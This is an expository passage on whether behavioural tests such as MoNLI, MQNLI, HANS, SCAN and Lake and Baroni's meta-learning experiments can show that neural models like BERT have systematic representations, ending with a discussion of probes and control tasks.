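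BERT kept its SNLI accuracy, so it can't be reversing everything. It must use some cue to decide when to reverse. The obvious cue is "not", but another is that the two sentences differ in only one word, which is true of every MoNLI pair and unusual in SNLI. A model that reversed the relation whenever it found a one-word difference would do well on both NMoNLI and SNLI without using "not". This model would fail on PMoNLI too, since those pairs also differ in one word.

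The test set is also less varied than its 200 examples suggest, because 152 of them depend on "dog" or "building". A model that got all of those right and guessed on the other 48 would average 176 correct answers, or 88 per cent. BERT got 180, so it could have handled those two words well and done little better than chance on the rest. Most of the words that Geiger and colleagues list for the test set look like the general member of their pairs, as "dog" is to "pug". If so, a model could get most of the test right knowing only that "dog" and "building" are general terms, whatever the other word was.

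The BERT with no pretraining and no SNLI training still scored 62.3 per cent. A score that far above 50 would be very unlikely if the 200 answers were independent coin flips, but a lucky guess about "dog" could settle 88 of them at once, so some of the excess may be luck. Some may also come from the way BERT divides words into tokens. It splits rare words into pieces, and specific words tend to be rarer than general ones, so the sentence with the more specific word will often have more tokens. A network could learn from the training examples that a longer premise goes with "neutral", and apply this to words it knows nothing about. This is only a conjecture about the artefacts that Geiger and colleagues suspected.

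### A rival that compares how general two words are

Even a model that does use "not" might be using it on the wrong thing. Consider a rival constructed for the purpose, which assigns each word *w* a number *g*(*w*) for how general it is. It might base the number on how common the word is, or on how many different contexts it occurs in. Write *p* for the swapped word in the premise and *h* for the one in the hypothesis. The rival works as follows:

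1. If *g*(*h*) > *g*(*p*), choose "entailment". Otherwise choose "neutral".
2. If "not" is present, switch to the other label.

As long as *g* ranks each word below its own hypernyms, this procedure gives the same answer as INFER on all 2,678 MoNLI examples. It also passes the held-out test, since *g* applies to words that never appeared under "not" in training. But it would fail on mismatched pairs, which MoNLI does not contain. For example, "furniture" is more general than "pug", so the procedure would label "She is washing a pug" as entailing "She is washing furniture".

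The rival explanation is not far-fetched, because the classifiers Levy and colleagues studied behaved in much this way. How plausible it is depends on the model's training. Many SNLI pairs replace one thing with an unrelated thing, and these pairs are usually labelled as something other than entailment, so a model that scores 90.5 per cent on SNLI has probably learned more than a ranking by generality. The rival is more plausible for a model trained only on NMoNLI, which contains no such pairs.

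The rival arguably has representational systematicity, since it has a separate value for each word, a comparison that works for any two words, and a general rule for "not". But it doesn't represent lexical entailment. So even if we grant that a model combines its representations systematically, a pass on MoNLI doesn't show what the model represents.

### Counting negative words in MQNLI

MQNLI was meant to be much harder, but it has a regularity that makes its labels easier to predict. Geiger and colleagues point out in their 2019 paper that it depends on how many times "no", "not every" and "does not" occur in the premise and hypothesis together. The total is always odd if the sentences contradict each other and always even if the premise entails the hypothesis. In the example about the tall kid and the rocks, the total is two, because the hypothesis has "no" and "does not" and the premise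 has neither, and the label is entailment.

Two imagined situations show why this holds. In the busy one, everyone the subject nouns apply to does everything the verbs describe, in every manner the adverbs describe, to everything the object nouns apply to. In the idle one, none of them does any of it to any of those things. (Both situations can include other people and objects, so that no phrase has to apply to nothing or to everything.) A sentence with no negative words, such as "every kid kicks some rock", is true in the busy situation and false in the idle one. Each negative word flips both truth values. Every sentence is therefore true in exactly one of the two, the busy one if it has an even number of negative words and the idle one if it has an odd number.

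If the premise entails the hypothesis, the hypothesis is also true in whichever situation makes the premise true. The numbers of negative words in the two sentences are therefore both even or both odd, so the total is even. If the two sentences contradict each other, the hypothesis is false in that situation, so one number is even and the other odd, and the total is odd.

Counting negative words doesn't identify the neutral pairs, which can have either kind of total. But the test set has equal numbers of the three labels, so a model that only counted negative words and never answered "neutral" would score about 67 per cent. None of the standard networks averaged more than 54 per cent on the hardest fair split, so they evidently did not use the regularity very well. BERT scored 88.5 per cent. A model could match that by correctly judging whether a pair is neutral 88.5 per cent of the time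 and using the count to label the pairs that aren't.

Telling them apart is still difficult, and BERT also trained on the relations between smaller phrases, which it could not work out by counting negative words. But the shortcut makes the score less informative than it looks. The composition tree distinguishes seven relations and passes them up through several steps, while the final answer requires only some counting and one hard decision between two options.

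### Putting a number on "weak"

How much should a pass change our minds? Bayes' rule gives the answer in terms of odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(pass | systematic) / P(pass | not systematic)

The prior odds are the odds, before the test, that the model has systematic representations. The fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a pass is for a systematic model than for a non-systematic one. Suppose the prior odds are 1 to 3 (a probability of 25 per cent) and a systematic model would pass 95 per cent of the time. These figures are invented, as are the two values in the table for the other models.

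| P(pass \| not systematic) | Likelihood ratio for a pass | Probability of "systematic" after a pass | After a fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 39% | 3% |
| 0.05 | 19 | 86% | 2% |

Both rows give the systematic model the same chance of passing and show the same observed result, but they differ in how well the other models would have done. If half of the other models would pass, a pass raises the probability that the model is systematic only from 25 to 39 per cent, so it is still more likely than not to be unsystematic. A fail on the same test is far more informative, as it lowers the probability to 3 per cent. This depends on the systematic model having a 95 per cent chance of passing, which is reasonable only if the training data are fair.

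P(pass | not systematic) is an average over all the ways of not being systematic:

P(pass | not systematic) = Σₖ P(rival *k* | not systematic) × P(pass | rival *k*)

A single plausible rival that is sure to pass keeps this number high. If an unsystematic model has a 40 per cent chance of being one that reverses every relation regardless of "not", the sum for NMoNLI is at least 0.4, however many other rivals the designer has excluded, and the likelihood ratio for a pass is at most 0.95/0.4, or about 2.4. Holding out the swapped words lowers the sum by making models that memorise word pairs fail, but models that ignore "not" or rank words by generality can still pass.

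Nobody knows the real values, because finding them would require a list of the solutions that training might produce and how often it produces each. Calling a pass weak evidence is therefore a judgement about which rival solutions are plausible, and people with different views about neural networks can reasonably disagree. The best available evidence on this comes from training the same network many times to see how much the solutions vary.

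### One hundred BERTs

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times. The runs started from the same pretrained weights and used the same examples, differing only in the order of the examples and the random initial weights of the output layer. On the MNLI development set, which comes from the same sources as the training data, every run scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent. On average, two runs gave the same label to 93.1 per cent of the examples. All 100 runs got the same 6,526 of the 9,815 examples right and the same 526 wrong.

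McCoy, Linzen and Ellie Pavlick had already built a dataset, HANS, to detect three shortcuts. A model that uses the lexical overlap shortcut answers "entailment" whenever all the words of the hypothesis occur in the premise. The subsequence shortcut requires the words to occur in one unbroken run, and the constituent shortcut requires them to form a complete grammatical unit. The shortcuts give the right answer for half of the examples in HANS and the wrong answer for the rest. HANS has only two labels, so the researchers counted both "neutral" and "contradiction" as "non-entailment". Guessing therefore scores 50 per cent.

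The 100 runs differed most on examples where lexical overlap gives the wrong answer, with scores from 5 to 55 per cent. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the five kinds of example in this group.

| Premise | Hypothesis | Lowest run | Highest run | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor visited the lawyer | The lawyer visited the doctor | 0 | 66 | 19 |
| The tourist by the manager saw the artists | The artists saw the manager | 4 | 76 | 41 |
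| The actors saw the author who the judge advised | The author saw the judge | 9 | 67 | 33 |
| The doctors saw the athlete and the judge | The athlete saw the judge | 12 | 72 | 45 |
| The student was stopped by the doctor | The student stopped the doctor | 0 | 4 | 1 |

The first row is close to Fodor and Pylyshyn's own example of John and the girl. One run never rejected the inference from a sentence to the same sentence with the two people swapped, while another rejected it two times out of three. Their MNLI scores differed by 1.2 points at most. A model is about equally likely to score 84 per cent on MNLI whether or not it distinguishes subjects from objects, so the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is close to 1 and the score is almost no evidence either way. The experiment shows that training runs that differ only in random details can reach quite different solutions with nearly the same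 score. It doesn't show that some runs had learned English syntax and others hadn't, because even the best were far from reliable on HANS.

The 90 per cent in the MoNLI result is the score of a single selected model, and other runs with similar scores may have solved the task in other ways. NMoNLI is a harder test than the MNLI development set, so models that pass it may vary less in how they solve it, but testing one model isn't enough to show whether they do.

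HANS is itself a behavioural test. To find out whether the runs also differed on the inside, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, compared the weights of the same 100 models. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the weights of two models, one can build a series of intermediate models by mixing them in different proportions:

θ_α = αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂, with α between 0 and 1

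Juneja and colleagues measured the loss (the quantity that training reduces) of these mixtures on MNLI examples. Two models lie in the same basin, a connected region of good solutions, if the loss stays low all the way from one to the other. If it rises in between, a barrier separates them. Earlier work on image classifiers had suggested that models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights all end up in one basin.

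The BERT models fell into two groups, with low loss between members of the same group and barriers between the groups. On the HANS examples where lexical overlap gives the wrong answer, the 12 models in the smaller group averaged 9.6 per cent, against 30.1 per cent for the larger group, although their MNLI averages were close, at 83.9 and 84.4. Juneja and colleagues conclude that the smaller group treats a sentence as an unordered set of words, while the larger one is sensitive to syntax. But the larger group was also more prone to the constituent shortcut, which is more sophisticated than lexical overlap because a model can use it only if it recognises grammatical units.

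The evidence suggests a link between weights and behaviour but doesn't settle it. The two groups differ slightly but consistently in MNLI accuracy, so the basins might partly reflect how well a model learned the original task. Juneja and colleagues also used the same MNLI examples to form the groups and to compare their accuracy. They found no clear groups among models fine-tuned from RoBERTa, which has the same design as BERT but was pretrained for longer. Those models also did much better on the lexical overlap examples. A basin is only a location in the space of possible weights, so knowing that two models lie in different basins doesn't tell us what algorithm either of them uses.

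### Rivals that never give a wrong answer

The rivals discussed so far all make mistakes somewhere, on PMoNLI, HANS or a sentence about furniture, so a better test could catch them. Philosophers have described a rival that makes no mistakes. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block defended the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal processing that produces it. He was arguing against defining intelligence as the capacity to give sensible replies to any sequence of remarks, a definition suggested by Alan Turing's test, in which a judge converses with a machine by teletype.

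Block's counterexample is a machine that can converse for an hour. Two people can type only finitely many sequences of sentences in that time, so a large team of programmers could in principle list every sequence in which the second person's sentences all make sense. The machine stores the list. When the judge types a sentence, *A*, the machine finds the sequences that begin with *A*, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, *B*. When the judge replies with *C*, it finds the sequences that begin with *A*, *B* and *C*, and prints the fourth sentence of one of them. Its replies are always sensible, yet Block held that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every reply in advance.

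No conversation of an hour or less could expose Block's machine, however clever the questions. *Behaviorism and psychologism* argues against Block that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal processing, shows that it lacks intelligence. If Block is right, no behavioural test of fixed length can guarantee anything about how a system produces its answers.

Block imagined Martians who behave like us but process information quite differently, and thought it would be chauvinism to deny them intelligence for that reason. His machine shows only that at least one kind of processing doesn't count as intelligent. Similarly, an NLI model might be systematic without using INFER.

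One objection is that nobody could build Block's machine. Block considers a rough estimate of 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences and a hundred sentences per conversation, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that the machine need only be logically possible, since he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. This is a good reply to a definition of intelligence, but it doesn't apply when a test is used as evidence of how a particular BERT model works, because we can rule out any mechanism too large to fit inside that model.

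How much this helps depends on the dataset. MoNLI has 2,678 examples, which a network with 110 million parameters could easily store in a table. The MQNLI tree generates more than 10²⁶ examples, far too many for any such network to store individually. If BERT did well across all of them, it would have to be using something more compact than a list. That could be a composition tree, or a shortcut such as counting negative words, which also needs very little storage.

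This argument also relies on the model's size, which is a fact about its insides. Block makes a similar point about a proposal to define intelligence as giving sensible replies without an explosion in the amount of searching. He says that anyone who adds that condition has already accepted that internal processing matters.

The four-sentence language of Goodale and Mascarenhas is at the opposite extreme. It is small enough for a bare list to be practical, and no test within the language could detect one. But a language with *n* names and one relation has *n*² sentences and only *n* + 1 words, so with 100 names a speaker needs either a list of 10,000 sentences or 101 words and a rule. The larger the language, the harder it is to believe that a speaker who gets everything right is using a list.

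MoNLI has many words and sentences, but its rule for negation has only four cases: two word relations, each with and without "not". A network could work out the relation, check for "not", and look up the label in a four-entry table, without any general operation of reversal. It would agree with INFER on every MoNLI example, including those with new words.

One way to tell a model that has learned to reverse relations from one that uses a table would be to train it on only one of the negated cases, such as pairs in which the second word is more specific, and test it on the other. A model that had learned to reverse relations should get the other case right, while one with a table would have no entry for it. But a split that leaves an entry empty is unfair by the 2019 definition. The simple learner behind that definition itself uses tables, so it passes every fair test even though it contains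 no general rules.

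## Could harder behavioural tests be enough?

A researcher could accept all this and still argue for more testing. If BERT might be reversing relations without checking for "not", we can test it on PMoNLI after fine-tuning. If it might be ranking words by generality, we can add pairs like "pug" and "furniture". Each new test is one that another rival would fail, so by the odds calculation a model that passes them all is more likely to be systematic.

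The way the field defines generalisation supports this reply. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, reviewed 449 papers on how language models generalise. They define compositional generalisation as the ability to recombine previously learned elements to map new inputs to their correct outputs, a definition that does not mention internal states. Much of the work they reviewed has practical aims, such as testing whether a translation system trained on edited text can handle noisy text from the internet, or whether a classifier works equally well for different groups of people. For these purposes, a wrong answer does the same harm whatever produced it. Goodale and Mascarenhas deny that systematicity is just a matter of behaviour, but they agree that behaviour matters most directly when people use language models and is the most immediate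 thing for a theory to explain.

Behavioural tests also have a good record of finding faults. Hupkes and colleagues describe how other researchers found, without needing to inspect a network's vectors, that a model can learn to label many SNLI and MNLI pairs correctly from the hypothesis alone. This is partly because hypotheses that contain a negation are often labelled "contradiction".

The reply is less convincing if the question is whether a model solves a task in the intended way, which Hupkes and colleagues list as a separate aim. Researchers with this aim reason that if a model has captured the compositional structure of language, it will handle new combinations, so a model that fails has not captured it. But success shows that a model has captured the structure only if no model could succeed without doing so.

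### Hadley's levels

Calling one test harder than another requires some measure of difficulty. Vegner and colleagues use a scale that Robert Hadley proposed in 1994, which grades learners by how far they can generalise beyond their training sentences. The example of weak systematicity below is theirs, and the other two examples extend it.

| Level | Training sentences | Test sentence |
|---|---|---|
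| Weak | "John loves Mary", "Jim loves John", "Mary loves Jim" | "Mary loves John" |
| Quasi | the same three, and "Jim knows that John loves Mary" | "Jim knows that Mary loves John" |
| Strong | sentences with "Mary" only as subject and other names in both positions | "John loves Mary" |

A weakly systematic learner can handle new combinations of familiar words if each word has appeared in the same grammatical position before. A quasi-systematic learner can also do this inside embedded clauses, if each word has appeared in the same position in a simple sentence. A strongly systematic learner can handle any kind of sentence, even when a word is in a position it never had in training. Hadley considered this level the closest to what people do.

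Vegner and colleagues find that many benchmarks fall short of the strong level. In SCAN, for example, a network translates commands such as "jump opposite left and walk thrice" into sequences of actions. One SCAN test withholds random commands from training. Even with 98 per cent withheld, each test command without an "and" still appeared in the training data about eight times on average. The network had therefore probably seen nearly every word in every position, and Vegner and colleagues suspect that this test requires only the weak level. Another test uses commands that need longer outputs than any in training, and requires at least the quasi level. A third uses a word that appeared only by itself in training. It is meant to test the strong level, but it includes no embedded clauses.

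It is hard to show that a pretrained network has more than weak systematicity. BERT was pretrained on 3.3 billion words of text, which must contain "dog" as subject and object, with and without "not", so the held-out words in NMoNLI are new only in fine-tuning. Vegner and colleagues suggest that claims of strong systematicity may have to be limited to models whose whole training the researcher controls.

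### New combinations and new sentence structures

Yanaka, Mineshima and colleagues (2020), in *Do Neural Models Learn Systematicity of Monotonicity Inference in Natural Language?*, generated NLI pairs from eight quantifiers and seven ways of making a phrase more general or more specific, such as swapping a noun for a hypernym or adding an adjective or a relative clause. Four of the quantifiers, including "some" and "a few", preserve the direction of entailment, and the other four, including "no" and "few", reverse it. Half of the pairs were entailments, so guessing scores 50 per cent.

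In the hardest version, the training set combined one quantifier with every kind of change, and every quantifier with one kind of change. The test set contained the remaining combinations. For example, a model might learn that "Some small dogs ran" entails "Some dogs ran" and that "No animals ran" entails "No dogs ran". It would then have to work out that "No dogs ran" entails "No small dogs ran".

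BERT scored about 75 per cent on these new combinations, while an LSTM and a tree-structured LSTM did little better than chance. When Yanaka and colleagues added the remaining changes for just two more quantifiers, one of each kind, BERT reached 100 per cent on the quantifiers still held out. Judged by this test alone, BERT had learned which way each quantifier works and could apply that to any phrase.

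The researchers next altered the test sentences slightly by adding an adverb at the start, as in "Slowly, several small dogs ran", adding a short opening phrase such as "Near the shore", or moving the changed phrase to the object position. All three networks did significantly worse, and the drop grew as the sentences became less like those in training. A network that had learned a rule about quantifiers should not be affected by "slowly". Yanaka and colleagues suggest that the networks were instead estimating the label from the beginning of the sentences. The first test could not detect this because its sentences all began in the same way.

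They also varied how deeply clauses were nested. Sentences at depth 1 have no embedded clause, and those at depth 3 have two, as in "Some animals which chased some cats which followed some dogs ran". The table gives BERT's average accuracy in per cent over five runs.

| Depths in training | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 | Depth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 100 | 100 | 75.2 | 55.0 | 49.9 |
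| 1, 2 and 3 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 77.9 | 53.5 |
| 3 only | 49.6 | 49.8 | 100 | – | – |

BERT had partial success on sentences one level deeper than those in training, though its score varied by about ten points between runs, and its score was close to chance on sentences two levels deeper. More surprisingly, the last row shows that after training on sentences with two embedded clauses, BERT did no better than chance on much simpler sentences with one or none. If it interpreted a long sentence by first interpreting its clauses, we would expect it to handle a short one too.

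This failure shows that the trained model's answers are not systematic, and that conclusion doesn't depend on whether the training data were fair. The data were not fair by the 2019 definition, because the training pairs had no labels for their smaller phrases, so the failure doesn't show that BERT is unable to learn the general rule.

### Accuracy without consistency

A model may also get most answers right and still treat the same word differently in different sentences. Goodwin, Sinha and O'Donnell (2020), in *Probing Linguistic Systematicity*, looked for this in four networks trained from scratch on an artificial language. The language's sentences follow a template with six slots, as in "All brown dogs that bark don't run", and the networks had to choose among the same seven relations as in MQNLI. The networks scored between 93 and 96 per cent on new sentences made of familiar words.

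Goodwin and colleagues then replaced the nouns and verbs with invented ones and kept the quantifiers, modifiers and negation. English speakers can tell that "All Jabberwocks flug" contradicts "Some Jabberwocks don't flug" without knowing what "Jabberwocks" or "flug" means. A network that has learned what "all", "some" and "don't" contribute to a sentence should be able to do the same.

In one test, both sentences contained the same invented words, so the answer depended only on the familiar ones. On pairs like the Jabberwock example, where exactly one of the two sentences must be true, the four networks' accuracy ranged from 24 to 91 per cent after training on about 52,000 pairs, and from 74 to 86 per cent after training on about 479,000.

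Another test measured whether networks labelled sentence pairs consistently when premise and hypothesis were swapped. Swapping turns entailment into reverse entailment, and the other relations also change or stay the same in a predictable way. Goodwin and colleagues swapped the sentences in pairs that a network had already labelled correctly. When exactly one of the two sentences must be true, the right label stays the same. Yet networks trained on the smaller set labelled only 57 to 67 per cent of these swapped pairs correctly, and those trained on the larger set 66 to 84 per cent. For every other relation, the figure was at least 87 per cent. The scores also varied widely depending on which invented words were used, although nothing else differed.

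Some of this may not be due to the quantifiers. Each invented word had a random vector that training had never adjusted, so a network had no information about how two of them relate. Goodwin and colleagues argue that a correct answer to the first pair shows that the network gave the words suitable meanings, but several word relations can lead to the same label, so the network may have been right by chance. An inconsistent answer might therefore come from an erratic comparison of the nouns. The test with identical words is less open to this objection, because its answers do not depend on what the words mean. The researchers also checked that the random vectors were similar in length and distribution to the trained ones.

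MoNLI would allow a similar check, since every pair also occurs with its sentences in the opposite order. The 200 test examples form 100 such couples. BERT's 20 errors could fall in as few as 10 couples or as many as 20, so it got both orders right in 80 to 90 of them. But consistency would not rule out the rival that compares how general two words are, because it ranks "plants" as more general than "flowers" whichever sentence comes first.

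### When a harder test withholds too much

Fu and Frank (2023), in *SETI*, tested six pretrained models, including BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on chains of two inferences. One inference depends on a verb. "Someone realizes that a boy is jumping into the water" entails that a boy is jumping into the water, but the same sentence with "hopes" does not. The other is an ordinary NLI pair, in which, for example, "A boy is jumping into the water" entails "A kid is jumping into the water". The chain is an entailment only if both inferences are.

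In the easier versions of the tasks, the models often did well on chains they had not seen. ALBERT and RoBERTa nearly solved one task after training that showed each kind of link only on its own, even when the test used different sentences. In most of the harder versions, accuracy fell by 40 to 100 points. Fu and Frank concluded that the models generalise poorly when they have not seen how to combine the links.

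One of the harder versions shows what may lie behind these drops. Training included only two of the four possible kinds of chain.

| Verb | Second link | Right label for the chain | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| realizes | valid (a boy, so a kid) | entailment | training |
| hopes | invalid (a woman, so a man) | non-entailment | training |
| realizes | invalid | non-entailment | test |
| hopes | valid | non-entailment | test |

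All the models scored about 50 per cent on the test chains. A model that used only the verb would score 50 per cent if the two kinds of test chain were equally common, because it would get the chains with "hopes" right and those with "realizes" wrong. A model that used only the second link would also score 50 per cent, with the opposite errors. Both rules fit the training data perfectly, as does the rule that either valid link is enough, so the data don't favour the intended rule that both links must be valid.

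This split is unfair by the 2019 definition because training includes only two of the four possible inputs to the function that combines the links, so even a perfectly systematic learner might fail. Fu and Frank expected this version to be intractable for much the same reason. They also found that most of the models improved drastically after two examples of the missing kinds of chain, though BERT needed more. As in the inoculation experiments, this quick recovery suggests that the models lacked information rather than the ability to combine what they had learned.

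Another of the harder versions had the opposite problem. The models all scored 100 per cent, but verbs like "hopes" had occurred in training only with the label "non-entailment", which was the right label for every test chain. Fu and Frank attributed the perfect score to this shortcut.

A designer can harden a test only so far by withholding data. Leaving some kinds of input out of training excludes models that store an answer for each kind, so training on only one of MoNLI's negated cases might distinguish a model that uses a lookup table from one that applies a rule of reversal. But it also leaves more rules that fit the remaining data. To count one of them as the right generalisation, the designer has to assume that it is the most natural one for a systematic learner.

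### The dispute over Lake and Baroni's network

The most prominent recent attempt to settle the matter with behavioural tests comes from outside NLI. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) reported that they had successfully addressed Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. Their method, meta-learning for compositionality, trains a network on a long series of small tasks so that it gets better at learning new ones.

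Each task is a miniature language whose sentences stand for rows of coloured circles. In the one Lake and Baroni used to compare the network with people, "dax" means a red circle and "fep" triples the circle before it, so "dax fep" means three red circles. "Blicket" puts the circle before it on both sides of the circle after it, and "kiki" swaps the material on either side of it. The network receives worked examples and a new sentence, and has to produce the right row of circles with its weights fixed. Lake and Baroni trained it on 100,000 tasks, each with its own randomly generated grammar.

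Twenty-five people took the same test, and their answers exactly matched the grammar 80.7 per cent of the time. The best of the trained networks scored 100 per cent when it chose its most probable answer, and 82.4 per cent when its answers were sampled from the probabilities it assigned. It also made some of the same kinds of error as people, such as translating every word as one circle. On a part of SCAN where "jump" appears only by itself in training but in longer commands in the test, the method cut the error rate from 99.27 to 0.22 per cent.

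Lake and Baroni's case depends on this comparison with people. Critics of Fodor and Pylyshyn had long argued that human language is less rule-like than the two supposed. The experiment gave some support to both sides, since most of the participants' answers followed the rules and many of their errors followed recognisable biases. A standard network, with no symbolic machinery built in, reproduced both patterns. Lake and Baroni acknowledge that the network failed completely on SCAN commands that required longer outputs than those in training, and that it does not automatically handle kinds of generalisation it has not practised. *Explainability Through Systematicity* quotes Paul Smolensky, a cognitive scientist who defended connectionism against Fodor and Pylyshyn in the 1980s, as calling the result a "breakthrough in the ability to train networks to be systematic".

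Goodale and Mascarenhas tested the released network on 100 randomly generated sentences in the same miniature language, trying each one with every assignment of colours to words. The network was right under every assignment for 51 sentences, under some assignments for 24, and under none for 25.

They examined one failure closely. The sentence, with English words in place of the invented ones, had the form "red surround blue after blue thrice", and "blue" had appeared in the worked examples only on its own. The network had succeeded on the nearly identical "blue surround blue after blue thrice", one of Lake and Baroni's own test items, but it was right on the new sentence for 46 per cent of the assignments. Lake suggested shuffling the worked examples in case their order had caused the failure, and accuracy rose to 64 per cent. Even after shuffling, accuracy was 76 per cent when the held-out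 colour was red and 41 per cent when it was yellow.

The network also depended heavily on its training data. Its training rules produced between two and eight circles, and it could not learn to repeat a circle nine times, or even once. When Goodale and Mascarenhas trained new networks without rules of length four, these networks could not reliably learn to repeat something four times, although their training had included shorter and longer repetitions.

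Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, raise a further doubt about the original test. Lake and Baroni held out 200 grammars to check the network during training. Apart from their words and colours, 179 of these use the same combination of rules as at least one of the 100,000 training grammars. The network could therefore have memorised patterns of rules and learned only to fill in the right words. Woydt and colleagues also ran the network ten times on each question in these held-out tasks, and it scored 41, 52 and 54 per cent on the three worst tasks. On the worst, it confused a word meaning "twice" with one meaning "thrice".

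Some errors count less against the network than others. Woydt and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which come from consistently applying a mistaken assumption, from erratic ones. Some of these miniature languages allow a sentence to be grouped in more than one way, as "two plus three times four" can be. A network that always chose the unintended grouping would be wrong every time, but its errors would be systematic. This might account for some of the 25 sentences that Goodale and Mascarenhas found to be always wrong. But the choice of grouping can't explain why yellow is harder than red, since the colours are interchangeable.

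A defender could also point out that nobody has given people the new tests, so we don't know whether the network is less systematic than people are. Goodale and Mascarenhas concede this, but they strongly doubt that people would show the same pattern, and they think it is up to the method's supporters to find out.

Both sides of this dispute relied on behavioural tests. That favours the behaviour-first position, because anyone could check the claim by writing new sentences, and doing so revealed errors that the original test had missed. But Goodale and Mascarenhas also argue that a perfect score on all 100 sentences would not have met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge, which was to explain why minds are systematic. Lake and Baroni describe a training procedure that often leads to systematic answers, but they don't show how the network produces those answers or why the procedure should guarantee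 them.

### From behaviour to structure

Vegner and colleagues distinguish three situations. In one, a model passes a test that doesn't require systematic behaviour, so the result is no evidence either way. SCAN may be such a test, because other researchers got good scores on it with simple modelling tricks. In another, the model passes a test that does require systematic behaviour. Fodor and Pylyshyn infer systematic representations from such behaviour, but their inference is a claim about what could explain the behaviour, not a theorem.

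A much weaker result is easy to prove. Suppose that a network turns the premise *p* into a vector *e*(*p*) before the hypothesis *h* has any influence, and then computes the label from the two:

label = *F*(*e*(*p*), *h*)

If two premises receive different labels with the same hypothesis, their vectors must differ, because otherwise *F* would receive the same inputs and return the same label. For example, "She danced" entails "She moved" but "She did not dance" does not, so a network of this kind that labels both pairs correctly must give the two premises different vectors. The same reasoning underlies the Myhill–Nerode theorem in computer science, which shows that the inputs a simple machine has to tell apart determine the minimum number of internal states it needs.

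The four networks that Goodwin and colleagues tested meet the assumption because they encode each sentence separately, but BERT does not, because even its first layer combines information from both sentences. Where the assumption holds, the proof shows only that the vectors differ. A network that gave every sentence its own arbitrary code, with nothing in common between the codes for "She danced" and "She did not dance", would satisfy the proof as well as one whose vectors had parts.

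Concluding that the vectors have parts, and not only that they differ, requires further assumptions, for instance that the network is too small to store a separate code for each sentence and that it would answer correctly on all sentences, including those outside the test. None of the NLI models discussed so far clearly meets both conditions, because MoNLI is small enough to memorise and BERT makes too many errors on MQNLI. Even a model that met both might use a compact shortcut, such as counting negative words.

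Failures are more decisive, but only about behaviour. A single clear failure, such as the one with the colour yellow, refutes the claim that a model's answers are fully systematic. The model may still have systematic representations, which is the last of the three situations that Vegner and colleagues describe. They give an example from COGS, a dataset in which networks translate English sentences into logical formulas. When other researchers rewrote the formulas in an equivalent notation, the same kinds of network did much better on new sentence structures, so the original notation contributed to some of the earlier failures.

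They also cite an experiment by Kobayashi and colleagues, who trained a transformer (the same type of network as BERT) on a task whose answers depend on several hidden variables. The transformer failed on new combinations of the variables, even though the researchers could recover their values from its internal vectors. When they added a second network that received these values directly, the combined system succeeded. The original network had the information it needed but did not use it on the new combinations, and the researchers could not have learned this from its wrong answers alone.

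## What does reading information from internal states add?

Kobayashi and colleagues decoded the hidden variables from their transformer's internal vectors. The usual tool for this is a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property of the input from one of the network's vectors. To train a probe, a researcher runs the network on labelled sentences without changing its weights and records the vector at one position for each sentence. The classifier then learns to predict the label from that vector alone. A linear probe, the simplest kind, multiplies the vector *h* by a matrix *A*, adds a constant vector *b*, and converts the result into probabilities:

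*p* = softmax(*Ah* + *b*)

In an NLI model, the property might be the relation between "plants" and "flowers". The researcher measures the probe's accuracy, usually on new examples, and compares it with the accuracy of always guessing the most common label.

A high score may mean that the network computed the property and encoded it in the vector, or that the probe learned to derive the property itself. If the vector identifies the words in the sentence, a large probe can learn which label goes with each word. Hewitt and Liang point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) that a sufficiently powerful probe can learn any task from vectors that preserve the whole input, given enough data.

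### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang's remedy is to train a second probe of the same design on a control task with meaningless labels. If the real task is to predict parts of speech, the control task gives each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and keeps it the same in every sentence. "Dog" might always count as a preposition. No knowledge of grammar helps with this, so the probe has to memorise the labels word by word. The selectivity of a probe is the difference between its two scores:

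selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

The table gives results, in per cent, for three probes that predicted parts of speech from the vectors of ELMo, a language model that preceded BERT.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

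The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task. But the probe with 1,000 hidden units can learn arbitrary labels nearly as well as real ones, so its 97.3 per cent accuracy is weaker evidence that ELMo's vectors encode parts of speech. Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0 points). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to tell which word a vector belongs to, which helps a probe memorise labels.

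The control score therefore depends on the vectors as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that the score reflects the probe alone, after its own probing method scored 74.5 per cent on a control task for parts of speech. The method ranked worst on selectivity among those compared, although the paper's other tests had suggested the opposite.

Selectivity also depends on how much there is to memorise. When Geiger, Lu, Icard and Potts probed their MQNLI-trained BERT for how pairs of quantifiers or negations combine, selectivity was close to zero, because a probe can easily memorise random labels for so few pairs. Longer phrases gave so many pairs that the control probes did no better than chance, so selectivity was accuracy minus chance. Higher selectivity for noun phrases than for quantifiers or negations therefore doesn't show that BERT represents noun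 phrases better.

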